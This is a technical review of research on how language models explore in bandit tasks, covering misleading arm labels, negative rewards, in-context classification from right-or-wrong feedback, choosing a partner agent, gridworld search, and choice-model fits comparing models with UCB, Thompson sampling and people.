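An average of ten scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.16, so the rise from 0.00 to 0.79 for Qwen3 with ranks is far too large to be chance. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

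Qwen3 could explore, since it tried all three arms when they had random names, but with helpful ranks as names in the bandit scenario it pulled only "Highest Reward" in every episode. OLMo mostly stayed with one arm even when the names were random strings, trying an average of 1.4 arms in the farm scenario and 1.2 in the clothing scenario. For OLMo, the labels mainly determined which arm it picked.

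Gemini failed badly only on the clothes task, where it tried about two of the three items on average. Austin and colleagues suggest that the other tasks were too easy for it and that it may rely more on prior knowledge as tasks get harder. This fits the results of a test with five arms, where misleading ranks in the bandit scenario gave Gemini a regret of 0.60 instead of 0.27, and it tried fewer than three arms.

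### What matching UCB means here

An agent that pulls each arm once loses 0, 25 and 50, or 75 in total. The worst possible loss over ten rounds is 500, so an agent that then stays with the best arm scores 75/500 = 0.15. Over T rounds, the score would be 1.5/T. The rewards have no noise, so one pull of each arm is enough to identify the best one, and Greedy would also score exactly 0.15. An agent can score lower only if it skips an arm and is lucky, or if it rightly trusts the labels.

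UCB hardly explores in this task. The researchers used the standard version, UCB1, which sets C = √2 in the formula given earlier and is designed for rewards between 0 and 1. After ten rounds, an arm pulled once has a bonus of only about 2.1, while the arms' averages differ by at least 25. UCB1 therefore pulls each arm once and never returns to the two weaker ones.

UCB would behave quite differently if the rewards were smaller. Austin and colleagues also gave the models rewards divided by 100 but report no UCB scores for that version. With means of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, UCB1 would pull the best arm five times, the middle one three times and the worst twice, for a regret of 0.35. A model with a regret of 0.15 would beat UCB by exploring less.

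The researchers repeated the tests with noise and found similar effects, but even the noisiest version is easy. Its standard deviation is 12.5, half the gap, so if each arm is pulled once, the best one gives the highest reward about 92% of the time. Telling the top two arms apart in the 2024 test's hard instance takes about 25 times as many pulls. Gemini's match with UCB therefore shows that it tries new arms when their names don't bias it against them, but is little evidence that it would return to an arm after bad luck. The failures are more informative, because a model that can't find the best of three arms without noise is unlikely to do so with noise.

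### Negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which gives means of −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stay the same, so Greedy and UCB would make the same choices, but the language models' choices changed. The table shows regret with misleading ranks in the bandit, farm and clothing scenarios, in that order, and includes the versions with rewards divided by 100.

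| Mean rewards | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 50, 25 | 0.79, 0.91, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.71, 0.90 |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.68, 0.95 | 0.42, 0.45, 0.35 |
| −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 | 0.23, 0.36, 0.47 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.16 |
| −25, −50, −75 | 0.28, 0.42, 0.38 | 0.17, 0.20, 0.15 |

With negative rewards, Qwen3 almost always found the best arm despite its label. When the labels were helpful ranks in the bandit scenario, however, the extra exploration raised Qwen3's regret from 0.00 to 0.15. Negative rewards also increased exploration when the labels were meaningless. With random strings as labels in the farm scenario, OLMo tried 2.8 arms instead of 1.4, and its regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14.

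A separate test measured how often models switched arms right after their first reward, with 20 runs per setting. Each model had to start with the arm that had the most attractive label and received a preset reward between −2 and 2, varied in steps of 0.1. OLMo and Qwen3 were far more likely to switch after a negative reward in all three scenarios. Gemini showed this effect only with real-world clothing labels, the condition in which it otherwise explored too little. The size of the reward had no consistent effect in this test.

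People show a similar but weaker tendency. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, analysed data from 198 people who, in each of several problems, chose 100 times between a safe and a risky option. 63% of them switched between options more often when the payoffs were losses, and 35% did so more often when the payoffs were gains. The difference was largest early on and reversed after about 60 choices.

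Austin and colleagues explain the models' behaviour by the text they learn from. Rewards in that text are usually positive, so the models expect positive rewards, and a negative one looks bad enough to make the untried arms look better. Designers of bandit algorithms produce the same effect deliberately with optimistic initialization, which gives every untried arm a high starting value. The lecture slides *Exploration and Exploitation* recommend it for encouraging early exploration, but warn that a greedy rule can still settle on a poor arm.

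The prompt may also contribute. It lists an "observed mean" for every arm, including those with no pulls, and the paper does not state which number appears there. If it is 0, a model that picks the highest number would switch away from any arm that returned −25 and stay with any arm that returned 25. With negative rewards, it would score 0.15 regardless of the labels, which is close to Qwen3's scores in the table. This cannot be the full explanation, because misleading ranks also did less harm when the rewards were 0.25 to 0.75 than when they were 25 to 75, and all of those rewards are positive. Testing a prompt that marks untried arms in words, as the 2024 prompt did, would show how much the number matters.

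### A warning and an instruction to explore

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. The first warns that action names may be misleading and need not correlate with reward. They tested the second, the sentence "Make sure to explore", only together with the warning. The table shows regret with helpful labels first, then with misleading ones.

| Model and task | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
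|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ranks, bandit | 0.00, 0.79 | 0.06, 0.47 | 0.16, 0.24 |
| OLMo, ranks, clothing | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.86 | 0.16, 0.25 |
| Qwen3, real-world, clothing | 0.04, 0.86 | 0.06, 0.79 | 0.16, 0.50 |
| Gemini, real-world, clothing | 0.07, 0.56 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.25 |

The warning was nearly enough for Gemini but did little for the open models in the clothing scenario. Adding the instruction made the models try almost every arm. This greatly reduced regret when labels were misleading, although Qwen3 still did badly in the clothing scenario. When labels were helpful, it raised regret to about 0.16.

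Part of the improvement is unrelated to the labels. The two additions also cut OLMo's regret in the farm scenario from 0.47 to 0.16 with random strings as labels, while the warning alone barely changed it. Gemini already explored enough with random strings, and the additions raised its regret in the clothing scenario from 0.15 to 0.18. The extra regret can only have come from returning to arms whose value it had already observed.

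### When a model should trust a label

Austin and colleagues are too strict in treating any influence of the labels as a departure from correct, reward-driven choice. Nothing in the tasks guarantees that the labels are meaningless, and outside an experiment labels usually carry information. For example, a shop assistant in a cold climate would waste time by testing tank tops on customers before recommending a flannel shirt. Austin and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of what labels mean may be the reason for using a language model.

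In the bandit scenario with rank labels, Qwen3's regret was 0.00 when the ranks were right and 0.79 when they were wrong. Its average regret is therefore lower than UCB's 0.15 if the ranks are right more than 81% of the time. For Gemini with the real-world clothing labels, the threshold is about 84%. The experiment used helpful and misleading labels equally often, which makes trusting them look worse than it would be in most real shops.

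The right amount of trust also depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose an agent has found an arm that pays 50, and the only untried arm will pay either 75 or 25. Trying it costs 25 once if it is worse, and gains 25 in each of the m remaining rounds, including the current one, if it is better. If p is the probability that it is better, trying it pays off when

$$p > \frac{1}{m+1}$$

p has to exceed 50% in the last round, 11% with eight rounds left, and about 1% with 98 rounds left. Ignoring an arm because of its name can therefore be reasonable in a ten-round episode but a serious mistake in a long one.

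In one episode, Gemini trusted misleading labels even after the rewards had contradicted them. The user wanted a shirt for a cold climate. After six rounds, the flannel shirt had averaged 25 over two pulls and the T-shirt 50 over four, while Gemini had never tried the tank top, whose reward was 75. With four rounds left, trying the tank top would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 20% chance of being better than the T-shirt. Gemini rejected it as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and chose the T-shirt.

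The warmer shirt had given a lower reward, so the evidence did not support the link between warmth and reward that could have justified this. In the next round, Gemini chose the flannel shirt again, on the grounds that its true mean reward might be higher because it suited the climate. A third test was not absurd, since the prompt describes the rewards as random, but the tank top was the only item for which Gemini had no reward data. In the ninth round, it rejected the tank top again for the same reason. If Gemini chose the T-shirt in the last round as well, its regret was 0.65.

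Research on Thompson sampling, an algorithm with explicit prior beliefs, describes the same trade-off. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) proves that some informative priors give much better regret guarantees. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) finds that with a poor prior, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{1/p}$, where p is now the prior probability of the true model of the task. Cutting p from 25% to 1% multiplies regret by five.

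A bad enough prior can hurt an agent for the whole task. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) constructs a task with safe arms that pay 1/2 on average and risky arms that may pay 3/4. A wrong prior makes a good risky arm seem so unlikely that Thompson sampling almost never tries one, so when a good one exists, the algorithm loses about 1/4 in nearly every round. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that the loss over H rounds is at most of order H²ε, where ε measures the distance between the wrong prior and the right one on a scale from 0 to 1. If each reward is at most 1, no agent can lose more than H, so this guarantee is only useful when ε is below about 1/H. Like the threshold for the untried arm, it allows less error in longer tasks.

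A bandit algorithm can start from a language model's knowledge and handle the exploration itself. In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict people's choices in surveys about vaccines, immigration and travel. They trained the bandit algorithm LinUCB on these predictions before it learned from the real answers, and reversed some of the predictions to test how much error it could tolerate. When the original predictions broadly matched people's preferences, this pretraining still helped with up to about 30% reversed, gave no benefit at around 40%, and did harm beyond 50%. When the original predictions were systematically off, pretraining could make LinUCB perform worse even with none reversed.

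Replacing predictions with random choices did less damage than reversing them. A random choice between two options matches the original prediction half the time, so replacing 70% of the predictions, the most the researchers tried, reverses only about 35% of them.

*LLM-PriorCB* divides the work similarly, with a language model estimating rewards from text beforehand and a bandit algorithm learning online. Using the knowledge in the labels may not require a language model to choose the arms. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary bandit algorithms the text as numerical embeddings. The algorithms matched or exceeded the accuracy of language-model agents at a fraction of the cost.

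## Small tasks beyond the plain bandit: classification by reward, gridworlds and choosing partners

Researchers have also tested exploration in tasks with more structure than a short list of arms. Models sorted customer queries into dozens of categories, chose which other model to consult, searched a grid for a hidden reward, or played guessing games. In the first two tasks, they again settled early. Their failures in the grid look more like poor planning or poor use of the history.

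### Classification from right-or-wrong feedback

*LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (2024) turns text classification into a contextual bandit. In each round, the model reads a new query, such as a bank customer's complaint about a declined transfer, and answers with a category. The only feedback is whether the answer was right. The categories are the arms, and the best arm depends on the query. The prompt doesn't list the categories, so the model has to discover them by guessing. A run lasts 10,000 rounds, or 5,000 for the two smaller datasets.

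The feedback has no noise, so the model never has to retry an arm that gave a low reward by chance. Failing to explore here means not trying new categories.

The simplest method, Naive, adds every query, answer and verdict to the prompt. The table compares it with two alternatives for Llama 3.1 8B, showing the percentage of 500 separate test queries that the model classified correctly at the end of the run. The last column shows the result when the prompt contained correct answers instead of the model's own.

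| Dataset (categories) | No history | Naive | All successes, temperature 2 | Random tenth of successes | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77) | 17.2 | 10.4 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 84.6 |
| CLINC150 (150) | 24.6 | 29.2 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 94.4 |
| NLU (68) | 33.8 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 84.4 |
| TREC (6) | 47.6 | 41.2 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

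With Naive, Llama learned little or got worse. On Banking77 it ended up choosing only a few of the 77 categories. The researchers blame a failure to explore and difficulty learning from negative feedback. At the start, Llama is wrong about five times out of six, so most of its history is failures. Each failure rules out only one of the 77 categories, but it also places a wrong category next to a query, where the model can copy it. Each copied mistake then adds another wrong category to the history, much as it did for Gemma 2 2B. Changing the temperature made little difference to Naive.

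The main remedy, called Stochastic, keeps only successes and builds a new prompt each round, including each past success with probability 0.1. After five successes, 59% of prompts contain no history, and Llama answers from general knowledge. Later, a category that Llama has got right only once is missing from 90% of prompts. An early success therefore cannot dominate every prompt, and Llama's guesses vary as the prompts change. By the end of the Banking77 run, a prompt still contains about 540 successes, which is plenty to learn from.

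This remedy both removes the failures and samples from what is left. The researchers also tested each change separately. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is for Banking77 and the second is for CLINC150.

| Past rounds in the prompt | Successes and failures | Successes only |
|---|---|---|
| All, temperature 2 | 18.4, 17.0 | 64.8, 83.6 |
| Random tenth, temperature 1 | 45.8, 58.2 | 66.0, 81.4 |

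Random sampling helped a great deal when the prompt included failures. With failures removed, it added almost nothing on these two datasets, although it did better on the other three and its accuracy rose more steadily. Sampling is therefore one way to restore exploration, but a high temperature can have much of the same effect if the history contains only successes. At lower temperatures, the version that kept all successes levelled off at a lower accuracy, which suggests that it needed the extra randomness.

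Only part of the improvement comes from the rewards. When the researchers removed the verdicts but kept the random sampling, accuracy still rose from 17.2% to 30.8% on Banking77 and from 24.6% to 38.8% on CLINC150. Seeing queries of the right kind evidently helps a model guess category names.

Building a new prompt for every round also takes a lot of computation, because the computer can't reuse its work on earlier prompts. On Banking77, Llama processed about 102 million tokens. A lighter version keeps eight prompts, picks one at random in each round, and adds each success to each prompt with probability 0.1. With this version, Llama did almost as well using only about 540,000 tokens. But Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5-mini collapsed. One of its prompts became biased towards a single category, and the successes from that prompt spread the bias to the others. With 32 or more prompts, Phi learned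 normally.

### When the categories lose their names

The researchers replaced each category name with an arbitrary number, because a name like "declined transfer" is easy to guess from a query about a declined transfer. They tested the models with and without examples of the correct mapping in the prompt. The table gives final accuracy on Banking77, CLINC150 and TREC, in that order.

| Model and history | Mapping not shown | Mapping shown |
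|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all successes | 45.4, 27.6, 79.0 | 17.8, 59.0, 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random tenth | 35.0, 16.2, 83.8 | 58.4, 65.0, 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, all successes | 17.4, 14.4, 90.0 | 77.8, 81.8, 89.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, random tenth | 21.4, 6.0, 87.6 | 79.2, 85.8, 87.2 |

Gemini's results on CLINC150 are the study's clearest evidence of an exploration problem. It reached 85.8% when shown the mapping, so it could learn and use the numbers, but only 6.0% with the same sampling method when it had to find them itself. With six categories instead of 150, a blind guess is right often enough that showing the mapping made almost no difference.

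Without category names or examples, random sampling also did worse than keeping all successes for Llama on both of the larger datasets. Llama can guess a meaningful category name again if the prompt omits it, but it can find an omitted number again only by luck. Sampling makes the model's guesses more varied by hiding most of its past successes, which does more harm when the model has nothing else to guess from.

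The rewards drove learning here. When the labels were numbers and there were no verdicts, accuracy did not improve. With Naive, Llama gave 72 correct answers in 10,000 rounds on CLINC150, where guessing would give about 67.

### Choosing a partner

In the delegation task of *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, a language model assigns each of 50 simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers simulated by a program. Peer A is right with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5, so the task is an ordinary two-armed bandit. The prompt includes a summary of each peer's record, an instruction to reason carefully, and a note that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored. The prompt that worked for GPT-4 in 2024 included similar help.

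UCB's choices formed a single cluster that favoured peer A while still testing B, whereas GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5 7B mostly stayed with one peer, often the worse one. Ending up with the worse peer is weak evidence of a mistake when the gap between peers is this small, because even after 25 questions each, the better peer would have the higher observed success rate only about three times in four. The mistake is committing after a few questions, when the agent has almost no evidence about the other peer.

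The researchers also varied peer A's skill while always keeping peer B's at 50%. Qwen often gave A nearly everything even when A was right only 10% of the time. The paper attributes this to overreaction to early results, but a peer that weak rarely has a good start. Qwen may instead have preferred the peer listed first, much as other models trusted misleading labels. Swapping the peers' names would help to separate the two explanations. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often stayed with one peer.

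A further test on Qwen separated choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Peer A was now right 60% of the time and peer B 40%. In one version, the prompt stated the UCB formula and Qwen did the arithmetic. In another, a program calculated the scores and Qwen only had to choose a peer. Lock-in means the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who calculates and who chooses | Lock-in | Regret |
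|---|---|---|
| Qwen, without the formula | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen, with the formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Program calculates, Qwen chooses | 0% | 9.9 |
| Program does both | 0% | 9.8 |

An agent that chose by coin toss at the start and never switched would have a lock-in rate of 50%. The regret figures must come from longer episodes or a different definition of regret, because an agent can lose at most 10 over 50 rounds when the gap is 0.2.

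Qwen followed the finished scores almost perfectly, so much of its remaining trouble with the formula was in the calculation. This fits the earlier explanation of Gemini 1.5 Pro's results in BanditBench, where the prompts gave the two UCB terms but not the rule for adding them. But when the program supplies the scores, Qwen only has to pick the larger of two numbers, and the exploration comes from the program.

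The paper's remedy, MACE, takes the choice of peer away from the language model. Each agent gets a LinUCB selector that predicts how useful each peer would be. Its inputs include how far a peer's last answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's, and how well the peer has done before. After the agent consults the chosen peer and revises its answer, the selector receives a reward based on the quality of the new answer and how much it improved on the old one.

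The researchers tested MACE on harder questions. In one task, ten copies of Qwen each held one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant to the question. In another, GPT-5 and three small models discussed science and mathematics problems. MACE had lower regret than random choice in both tasks. In the passage task, agents that chose their own partners did worse than random choice, although they had the same information as MACE and were told to explore. In the science task, GPT-5 consulted Qwen, one of the three small models, in 294 of 297 interactions.

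The passage task differs from a bandit with one best arm because the relevant passages move between agents. No peer is best in the long run, so an agent has to use the latest answers to decide whom to ask. Poor results may come from misjudging those answers as well as from failing to explore. MACE needs the correct answers to calculate its training rewards, but after training, with its weights frozen and no further feedback, it still did better than the other methods on a new question set.

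### Searching a grid for a hidden reward

Sasso and colleagues tested their four models on a five-by-five grid, where the model moves up, down, left or right at each step. In the easy version of the task, the reward is in a fixed corner and the prompt states where. In the hard version, the reward is in a random cell and the model has to search for it. The prompt lists every earlier move and its result.

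The researchers tried three prompts. The first asked only for an action, the second asked for a plan and then an action, and the third told the model to use its record of past moves when planning. When the models were told the reward's location, they reached it in 95–100% of episodes. The table shows their success rates when they had to search for it.

| Model | Action only | Plan | Plan using past moves |
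|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 68% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 68% | 86% | 86% |

The models often went back to cells they had already searched. Sasso and colleagues attribute this to trouble using memory over many steps. The prompt contained all the necessary information, including a record of the models' moves, but they used that record badly. Asking for a plan helped GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 but made Gemini 1.0 much worse.

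This task requires the model to search for something unknown, but it lacks the main difficulty of a bandit. The model gives up no reward while it searches, and one visit shows whether a cell contains the reward. An agent that starts in a corner and sweeps the rows one by one finds the reward within 24 moves. The failures therefore point to weak planning or record-keeping rather than a reluctance to try options that look bad. The success rates are also hard to judge because the paper does not report the maximum number of steps, and even random movement would find the reward given enough of them.

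The researchers tested a hybrid with a standard RL agent on the Atari game Freeway, not on the grid. The agent learns with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy through trial and error. Occasionally, a vision-language model, which can read the screen, takes over for some steps, and PPO then continues learning from the resulting state. Over 100,000 steps, the hybrid learned faster than both PPO alone and PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar situations.

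Freeway is close to the best case for such a hybrid. The player has to cross a road by moving up, and GPT-4o identified this strategy without any training, scoring 21 points compared with about 30 for a person. Sasso and colleagues chose the game for this reason and treat the result as an upper bound on what the method can gain. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly named the goal of fetching a key but scored 0 because it could not time its jumps. In Freeway, the model mainly contributes knowledge of where to go, much as the language models in Harris and Slivkins's experiments proposed good candidates for UCB.

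### Training on many games at once

The remedies so far were specific to one kind of task. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to gather information in general. Their method, PAPRIKA, fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on ten groups of text games, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery, customer support and a bandit.

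Many of these games have no equivalent of UCB to imitate, so the model learns from its own best attempts. It plays each training task 20 times (100 times for the code-breaking game Mastermind), at a temperature of 1.5 and with a filter that removes very unlikely words. The researchers pair the best attempt, the one that succeeds in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen worse one. They first train the model to reproduce the successful attempts and then to prefer the better attempt in each pair. The preference part of the second stage maximizes

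$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)} - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right)$$

where $a_t^w$ and $a_t^l$ are the model's responses in the better and the worse attempt, and $h_t^w$ and $h_t^l$ are the histories before them. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows when training makes the better attempt more likely, relative to the initial model, than the worse one. This can happen even if both become less likely, so the researchers also keep rewarding the model for reproducing the better attempt.

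After training on about 22,500 attempts from all ten groups, the model's average success rate rose by 47% of its original value. It also needed fewer turns, which suggests that it asked better questions and made better guesses. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. This is a harder test than the one for Gemma 2, which was trained and tested on the same game, tic-tac-toe. On the bandit, training on the other nine groups raised the success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. Both figures are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests at least 400 episodes, and with that many the difference is far too large to be chance. Transfer to Mastermind was minimal, and the researchers expect that performance on some tasks may not improve or may even get worse.

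The bandit result is the most direct evidence here that exploration skills can transfer, but the task differs from the usual one. The model pulls arms for 20 rounds and then names the one it thinks is best. Only the final answer counts, so the model loses no reward by trying a poor arm. An agent that always spreads its pulls evenly can do reasonably well. On the hard instance of the 2024 test, four pulls of each arm would identify the best one about 42% of the time. That figure is not a baseline for the task Tajwar and colleagues used, which had randomly drawn means with a minimum lead for the best arm. Comparing their result with even pulling on the same task would show how much of the 62% requires skilled exploration.

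The success rate also depends on several abilities. A model can fail by pulling the wrong arms, misreading the rewards or answering in the wrong format. Practice on other games could reduce any of these errors. Guiomar and colleagues found that extended reasoning helped models interpret evidence more than it helped them gather it, so a better final answer need not come from better pulls. One could test interpretation separately from gathering by giving the trained and untrained models the same 20-round histories and comparing their final answers, then test gathering by comparing the histories each model produces itself.

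## Inferring the strategy from choices, reasoning and activations

A model that explores well may be following a known procedure such as UCB, or a rougher heuristic that gives similar results. The difference matters when the task changes. For example, the version of UCB that Qwen 2.5 learned did well over 300 rounds but can abandon a good arm permanently. Researchers have looked for a model's strategy in its choices, in the reasoning it writes, and in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt. Choices have provided the strongest evidence, but researchers can more easily use them to rule out strategies than to identify the one a model uses.

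### Histories that separate Greedy from UCB

Greedy and UCB pull the same arm after most histories. Suppose an agent has pulled two arms 19 times in total, the rewards are 0 or 1, and UCB uses C = 0.5. UCB picks the arm with the lower average only if that arm's bonus is larger by more than the difference in averages. The table counts the combinations of successes on the two arms that lead the rules to choose differently. It leaves out combinations with equal averages, where Greedy could pick either arm.

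| Pulls of each arm | Extra bonus of the less-pulled arm | Combinations with different choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 0.01 | 1 of 110 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.16 | 10 of 90 |
| 17 and 2 | 0.40 | 13 of 54 |
| 18 and 1 | 0.66 | 11 of 38 |

When the arms have been pulled almost equally often, the rules disagree only if one has nine successes in ten pulls and the other has eight in nine. When one arm has been pulled 18 times and the other once, the rules disagree if the single pull failed and the first arm has between 1 and 11 successes. A history that distinguishes the rules therefore needs one rarely pulled arm and another whose success rate is only moderately higher.

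Ordinary episodes contain few histories in which UCB and a greedy strategy choose different arms, so a greedy model can agree with UCB in nine rounds out of ten. Distinguishing UCB from Qwen's version also requires a long period in which the agent ignores an arm, because the two differ in how the arm's bonus changes during that time. To identify a strategy, it is therefore better to construct these histories than to wait for them to occur.

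### The horizon task

The horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a standard psychological test for inferring how a player explores from their choices. The player first sees four rewards from two options, split either three and one or two and two, and then makes either one choice or six. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, uses the first free choice to separate directed from random exploration. If the split was unequal, picking the option seen only once counts as directed. If it was equal, picking the option with the lower average reward counts as random.

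In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave a text version of the task to the largest GPT-3 model at temperature 0. GPT-3 had lower average regret than people (2.72 against 3.24), but its choices suggested that it was not the better explorer. People pick the less familiar option more often when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. GPT-3 showed no such effect, and it strongly preferred the option it had already seen three times.

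In games with equal information, GPT-3 tended to pick the option with the higher average, though not always. Binz and Schulz describe this as a rudimentary form of random exploration. Because the model ran at temperature 0, "random" here can only mean that the averages did not explain all of its choices.

Even UCB would fail the comparison between short and long games. Its bonus depends on how many rounds have passed, not on how many remain, so it would pick the less familiar option equally often in both kinds of game. The missing horizon effect therefore does not rule out UCB, but GPT-3's preference for the familiar option does.

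### Weights for value, uncertainty and repetition

A choice model estimates how strongly each of several quantities affects an agent's choices, using all of the choices rather than the one per game that the horizon task uses to classify exploration. Zhang and colleagues fitted such models to the choices of people, algorithms and language models in the two tasks described earlier, one with two fixed arms and ten rounds and one with four drifting arms and 300 rounds.

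Their models assume that an agent keeps an estimate Q of each arm's mean and a standard deviation S for its uncertainty about that estimate. The Kalman filter calculates both from the history. In the two-armed task, the arms' means have a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in a single reward has a variance of 10. If S starts at 10, the first pull of an arm moves Q 91% of the way to the observed reward and reduces S to 3.0.

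For two arms, the probability of choosing arm 1 is

$$P(a_t = 1) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

where Φ converts any number into a probability (0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%) and

$$V = Q_1 - Q_2, \qquad RU = S_1 - S_2, \qquad TU = \sqrt{S_1^2 + S_2^2}$$

V is the difference in estimated value between the two arms. RU, the relative uncertainty, is positive if the agent knows less about arm 1. TU is the total uncertainty about both arms.

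*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) explains that UCB's choices depend on V and RU, while Thompson sampling's choices depend on V and TU. Under UCB, a difference between the bonuses can outweigh the difference in value. Under Thompson sampling with normal distributions, the difference between the two draws has mean V and standard deviation TU, so the agent chooses arm 1 with probability Φ(V/TU). An agent that follows Thompson sampling exactly should therefore have $w_3 = 1$ and the other two weights equal to zero. A positive $w_2$ indicates directed exploration, and a positive $w_3$ indicates choices that become less random as the agent learns.

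A second model, which works for any number of arms, adds a weight for repetition:

$$P(a_t = k) \propto \exp\left\{\beta\left[Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(a_{t-1} = k)\right]\right\}$$

The last term adds ρ to the score of the arm the agent has just pulled. A larger β makes choices less random, and φ measures how much reward the agent would give up for each unit of uncertainty. Leaving out the repetition term can hide directed exploration, because the arm just pulled is one of those the agent is least uncertain about. For people in the four-armed task, φ is 0.88 with the repetition term and 0.16 without it.

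### Fits to people and language models

The human data for the two-armed task come from 45 people the psychologist Samuel Gershman studied in 2018. He found that they mixed directed and random exploration, as *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts. The table gives the average weights that Zhang and colleagues estimated. The last column shows the chance of trying the untried arm in round 2, calculated from $w_2$ assuming that the first reward left both estimates equal and that S starts at 10.

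| Agent | $w_1$ (value) | $w_2$ (relative uncertainty) | $w_3$ (value over total uncertainty) | Chance of trying the new arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 84% |
| UCB | 0.07 | 0.41 | 1.06 | over 99% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.06 | −0.32 | 0.18 | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.18 | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.17 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 38% |
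| Gemini 2.0 Flash, chain of thought | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.36 | −0.01 | −0.71 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 92% |
| o3-mini, low effort | −0.11 | 0.07 | 2.34 | 69% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.86 | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | −0.36 | 0.25 | 2.11 | 96% |
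| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.95 | over 99% |

More reasoning raised $w_2$ in all five pairs, whether it came from a request to "think out loud" or from a reasoning model's settings. In four of the five, $w_2$ ended above the human average. Changing the temperature had no clear effect on the fitted weights of the ordinary models. The two value weights, $w_1$ and $w_3$, overlap, so a negative $w_1$ with a large $w_3$ does not mean that a model prefers worse arms.

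Stronger directed exploration did not always reduce regret in such short episodes. Regret over ten rounds rose from 10.9 to 16.6 when DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought, and from 11.9 to 14.1 when o3-mini used high effort. It fell for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Zhang and colleagues extended the same task to 300 rounds, the models with the most reasoning came close to UCB's regret.

The model's results call for caution because it badly misdescribes Thompson sampling, one of the procedures it should identify. If the two estimates are equal, Thompson sampling tries the new arm half the time, but the fitted weights in its row imply 1%. The mismatch may have arisen because the simulated algorithm started from different beliefs about the arms.

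The results from the four-armed task are harder to interpret. φ was between −2.5 and −4.2 for the reasoning models with the most reasoning, compared with 0.88 for people, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models failed to direct their exploration effectively. But UCB, which is designed for directed exploration, had a φ of −10, probably because it measures uncertainty differently from the choice model. UCB counts pulls and assumes fixed means, whereas in the choice model the uncertainty about a drifting arm grows while it isn't pulled. An arm that UCB pulled often but not recently therefore has a small bonus in UCB and a large S in the choice model.

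The two models' regret was also close to people's. Over the 300 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 lost 1,532 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking lost 1,551, while people lost 1,509. UCB lost 2,308.

Further checks show that the fitted weights can mislead. Zhang and colleagues fitted the second model to an epsilon-greedy agent in the two-armed task with 300 rounds. With ε = 0, which is plain greedy choice, φ was 3.3. With ε = 0.9, it was 27, although such an agent chooses almost at random and ignores uncertainty. Random pulls often land on neglected arms, so φ can be high even when the agent has no preference for those arms. They therefore treat the weights as a projection of behaviour onto a few interpretable dimensions, not as a description of what happens inside the agent.

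They also fitted a model in which the agent adds random noise to each arm's average and reduces that noise as it pulls the arm more often. Under this model, o3-mini reduces its exploration too fast, even though its large $w_2$ indicates strong directed exploration. Both results could fit an agent that quickly checks an untried arm and then settles on one choice. A weight averaged over a whole episode cannot show whether the agent would return to an arm it had stopped pulling.

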